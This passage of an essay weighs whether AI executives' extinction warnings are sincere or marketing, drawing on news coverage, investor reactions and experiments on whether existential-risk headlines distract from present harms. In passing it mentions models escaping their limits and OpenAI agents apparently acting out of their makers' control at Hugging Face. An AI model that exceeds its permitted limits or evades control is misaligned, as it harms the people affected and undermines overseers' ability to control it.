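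Zuckerberg also continued to criticize doomsday talk. In an August essay, described in Hebrew by the Israeli newspaper Globes, he was surprised by how much doom he heard from people who build AI. He couldn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and most of humanity's relevance would hurry to build it. He also objected to concentrating power in a few hands in the name of safety. In September he rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that companies already had reasons to be careful because customers would avoid misaligned agents and victims could sue. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him as saying that trust and alignment "will differentiate agents and models". He was marketing safety as a selling point, which doesn't require talk of extinction.

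Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, thinks Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown because Meta was trying to catch up. That is plausible, since an agreement to slow down might have kept Meta behind. But a company that is behind can also gain if the leaders slow down and it doesn't. Musk supported Amodei's essay while xAI was trying to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic. Being behind could explain both men's responses, so it doesn't predict how an executive will respond.

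Nadella's tone changed the most. *Microsoft CEO wants people to shut up about AI being bad* (Bellamy, 2026) reports that in June he told the Wall Street Journal that too much doom talk was making it harder to win over the public. This is a hostile summary, so his own words in the Journal would be better evidence. *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) reports that on 13 September he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and said that superintelligence was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. In the fuller text in Hindustan Times, he also says that companies should not depend on any one model provider and that a handful of organisations must not control superintelligence. That suits Microsoft, which offers customers a choice of models.

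The best evidence of Amazon's position from that month is a company statement. A spokesperson told reporters that Amazon did not see "a choice between progress and safety", and the company didn't support an industry-wide slowdown. The statement doesn't show whether Bezos had changed his mind.

The theory that executives say whatever suits their products fits all four leaders, but mostly because someone can find a suitable commercial motive for each of them afterwards. Comparing people at the same company is a better test. Hassabis and Pichai share an interest in the same models, yet Hassabis warns about extreme risk far more often. At Microsoft, Kevin Scott signed the extinction statement and Nadella did not. Their products can't explain these differences, but their personal beliefs can. Their jobs can also explain some of the gap, since a chief executive has to reassure investors more often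 than a scientist does.

### Testing the marketing explanation

The most obvious problem for the marketing explanation is that some warnings came before any product, such as Amodei's in 2013 and Altman's in February 2015. Altman's warning is less clear evidence, because three months later he was asking Musk to support a new laboratory. Even so, it is unlikely that either man invented his fear to sell chatbots. The early warnings don't refute Serazio's version of the explanation, since a sincere old warning can still work as an advertisement.

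Marketing should also affect what companies say in their advertisements. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. He thinks an unpopular technology has to seem acceptable in ordinary life before people will adopt it. If so, extinction is a poor message for consumers, and the marketing explanation is more plausible for statements aimed at investors, engineers and large business customers.

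Chris Lehane's request to the industry in April 2026 fits this division. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, reports that Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called some of the conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible" and warned that it had consequences. He wanted companies to explain better how AI would benefit families and society. Lehane would have had little reason to ask for less fear if he had thought it was selling OpenAI's product.

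The circumstances make the request weaker evidence than it first appears. The week before, a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, and the authorities found a manifesto warning that AI would cause human extinction. An employer would want calmer language after that even if the old language had been profitable. Lehane was also responding to a wider backlash over jobs, electricity bills and children's safety. In an NBC News poll, only 26% of US voters viewed AI positively, while 46% viewed it negatively. He criticised both "doomers" and people who promise that everyone will live in beachside homes and paint watercolours. His request does show that, by the spring of 2026, the person in charge of OpenAI's public affairs thought alarming language was reducing public support for the industry.

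The best natural test came in September, when Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported his warning weeks before the company was to sell its shares. Axios reported that people widely saw Evan Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or a calculated dose of fear marketing. Most investors were not alarmed. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reports that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P, said no when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence called the attention "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

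Peck also describes how fear might raise profits. If AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. This works much better for cyberattacks than for extinction, because a bank can buy protection against hackers but nobody sells protection against extinction. But the investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some shareholders worried the White House might respond to the warnings by taking a stake in the company, which would dilute their own.

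Anthropic's shares rose 17% above the offer price when trading began in November, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The warnings evidently didn't ruin the sale. But nobody can know what the shares would have sold for without them, and investors also had the company's rapid growth to consider.

The posts also make poor marketing. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* observed in April that laboratories had begun to pair their warnings with solutions. When Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find flaws in a wide range of software, it also announced a project with other technology companies to fix such flaws before the model's general release. Customers hear that the model is powerful and that its maker is responsible. Hubinger, by contrast, announced a danger and added that Anthropic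 did not yet have a plan for dealing with it, an admission that a marketing department would probably have deleted.

凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarizes, in Chinese, a discussion in which TechCrunch journalists drew a similar distinction. Kirsten Korosec suggested that stories of models escaping their limits may unintentionally show off the companies' abilities. Sean O'Kane replied that recent incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, looked more like companies losing control than publicity. Anthony Ha pointed out that Coxon had given up his job, unlike the executives who talk about the danger and stay.

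The evidence therefore fits marketing as an effect on some investors better than it fits marketing as the executives' original motive.

### The distraction argument

Critics also claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination, false information and job losses. A 2023 editorial in Nature told people to stop discussing tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that such narratives "are not constructive". This criticism concerns the effect of the warnings, so it could be true even if every executive were sincere.

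Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024: one with 3,000 Americans, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one with 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

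Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three measures. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

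| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

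If the headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. Only one of the seven changes is negative, and it just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It also disappeared in the larger third experiment. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This is fairly strong evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss present harms.

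The experimental evidence is much weaker on the effects of years of coverage, or on people who decide what others hear. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, but a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

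*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a paper by philosophers, reconstructs the institutional version of the argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from present harms.

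For each supposed effect of talk about extinction, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Technology executives already had great influence over policy, and the tobacco and energy industries gained theirs by playing down risks. On legislation, the philosophers cite California, where in 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

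The seven philosophers also question the second step, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. If a law makes companies test their models, the tests can uncover present faults as well as future ones. They concede that some choices do conflict. For example, someone who mainly fears a superintelligence might consider it a poor use of time for a developer to remove biased text from its training data to reduce discrimination. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risk, so a sceptical reader may want to check the examples.

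California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed mainly at severe risks from the most advanced models, so the fourth effect now exists to some extent. It is less clear whether it has displaced anything, since Connecticut also passed a broad AI law in 2026. Counting bills, hearings and enforcement staff for each kind of harm, before and after 2023, would test this better than listing examples on either side.

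### Motive and truth

A warning can be true even if the executive who gives it profits from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive has a 0.9 probability of warning the public if the danger is real, because he is worried, and the same probability if it isn't, because he likes the publicity. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the warning is no evidence either way, and a reader who put the danger at 10% beforehand should stay at 10%. A critic who lowers the figure to 2% after noticing the motive is mistaken, because the warning would count against the danger only if the executive were more likely to give it when AI was safe.

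Readers then need evidence that doesn't depend on the executive's word. The reports by METR and Redwood Research on what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face are better evidence of danger than any remark by Altman, even though they describe something far less severe than extinction. An experiment that other researchers can repeat is stronger evidence than either.

A sincere speaker can still be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the methods behind modern AI. They disagree so completely about the danger that, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes, at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. OpenAI may have been sincerely wrong in 2019, when it withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous. A Straits Times columnist treats the episode as publicity, pointing out that OpenAI later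 released the model and that little followed except greater curiosity about the company. That result shows that the fear was excessive, but it is equally consistent with sincere concern and a desire for publicity.

Self-interest can also affect what people honestly believe. Someone who has spent ten years building AI may easily believe that it is the most important technology in history, which makes both utopia and extinction seem more likely. Huang may believe just as honestly that his business, which is worth trillions of dollars, threatens nobody.

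Huang also argues from experience. Scribner reports that he told the podcaster Ezra Klein the forecasters of doom have a "literally horrible" track record. That is a fair criticism of anyone who confidently predicted a disaster that didn't happen. It is a weak criticism of someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction by a certain date, because that person thought survival was 90% likely. Nobody could survive to see an extinction forecast come true, so we would find no successful ones whether the forecasters were right or wrong. Huang told Klein that a 10% estimate was not grounded in science, but neither is his own figure of 0%, which is a bolder claim because it rules the disaster out completely.
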